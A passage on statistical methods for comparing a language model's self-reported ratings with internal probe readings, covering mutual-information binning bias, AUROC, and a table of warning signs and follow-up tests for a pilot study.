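Expected ratings must be grouped into bins before calculating mutual information because nearly every one is unique. Without bins, each value occurs in only one state and seems to identify it perfectly, so the estimate is a full bit for two equally common states even if the ratings are random. As with entropy, the analyst must use the same bins for every scale. A probe reading used as the criterion also needs bins, which increases the estimate's upward bias. With five probe bins, ten ratings and 200 conversations, the bias is about 0.13 bits, more than the 0.105 bits that small models' ratings shared with their probes after the question.

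AUROC or a rank correlation therefore remains the better main measure for a pilot. Corrected mutual information is a useful check for patterns without a consistent direction, such as middling ratings in one state and ratings at both extremes in the other.

### Warning signs in a pilot

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every rating is the same | the ratings have collapsed, or the conversations are too alike | read the answer distribution, and add conversations that differ more on the criterion |
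| High entropy but almost no corrected information | noise, or a preference for certain numbers | ask a question without content on the same scale |
| The longest scale wins only on raw information | estimation bias | run the shuffled control and compare AUROC |
| Uneven codings change which average is higher | the two distributions cross | fit an ordered probit model with unequal spread |
| The best scale in the first half does poorly in the second | a lucky choice among many scales | compare it with the simplest scale on new conversations |
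| Single ratings give a clear result, but whole conversations do not | dependent ratings | collect more conversations, not more turns |
| Ratings of a statement and its opposite rise together | a tendency to agree | add more reverse-keyed items |
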